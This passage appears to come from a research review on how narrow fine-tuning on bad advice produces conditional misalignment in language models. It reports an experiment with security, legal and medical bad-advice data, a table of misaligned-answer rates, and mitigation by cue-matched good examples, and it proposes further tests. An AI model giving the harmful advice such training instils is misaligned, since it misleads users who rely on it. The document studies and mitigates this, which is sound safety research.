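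Whether the habit stays there also depends on whether good examples share the cue. Mai and Kaczér argue that conditional misalignment persists because the subject of the bad examples appears only alongside bad answers. They mixed 600 pieces of bad advice with 5,400 ordinary conversations, then added 1,200 good examples. For some models, all 1,200 were general. For others, 600 were general and the other 600 were copies of them with the same good answers, but with a sentence from the fine-tuning data attached, such as a user's remark about a suspected security breach. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers when a general question came with a sentence about the subject of the bad advice.

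| Added examples | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 16.9% | 22.0% |
| 1,200 general good examples | 7.5% | 13.9% | 18.3% |
| 1,200 good examples, half with an added sentence | 2.0% | 2.1% | 4.1% |

The last two rows had the same number of good examples, so the added sentences caused the difference between them. In a separate test with only bad advice in the original data, copying good examples without adding a sentence didn't help. Sentences from everyday conversations provided about three quarters of the benefit, which suggests that the model mainly needed examples of good answers given after a user had described some situation. The models still gave bad advice when asked directly about the original subject, so the method limited how far the habit spread but didn't remove it.

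Good behaviour can also spread to similar contexts where it is harmful. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models doing this with answers that were right in their training context. The researchers trace the problem to the model's internal activity, which is similar for prompts from both contexts before training starts.

The goblin case and the insecure-code experiments differ in the habit, the type of training, the cue and the reuse of outputs, so comparing them doesn't show that verbal habits spread while values stay contained. A fair comparison would teach a verbal habit and a value in the same way, under the same prompt and at the same share of the data. Zhao and colleagues compared several habits, but every example in a run used the training prompt, so their main results don't show what happens when only a few do. Researchers could also measure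 the effect of OpenAI's loop by training two models that differ only in whether their data includes answers from earlier versions.

Preference pairs about a rare topic are also untested. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their result extends from prompts to topics. If it does, training on 100 grief pairs without a special system prompt should change the default persona and make the model more honest in general. Otherwise, grief may work like a trigger, making the model more honest only with bereaved users. An experiment could distinguish these outcomes by asking the trained model about a dead cat, a failed exam and a bad first novel, with and without a mention of a recent death.
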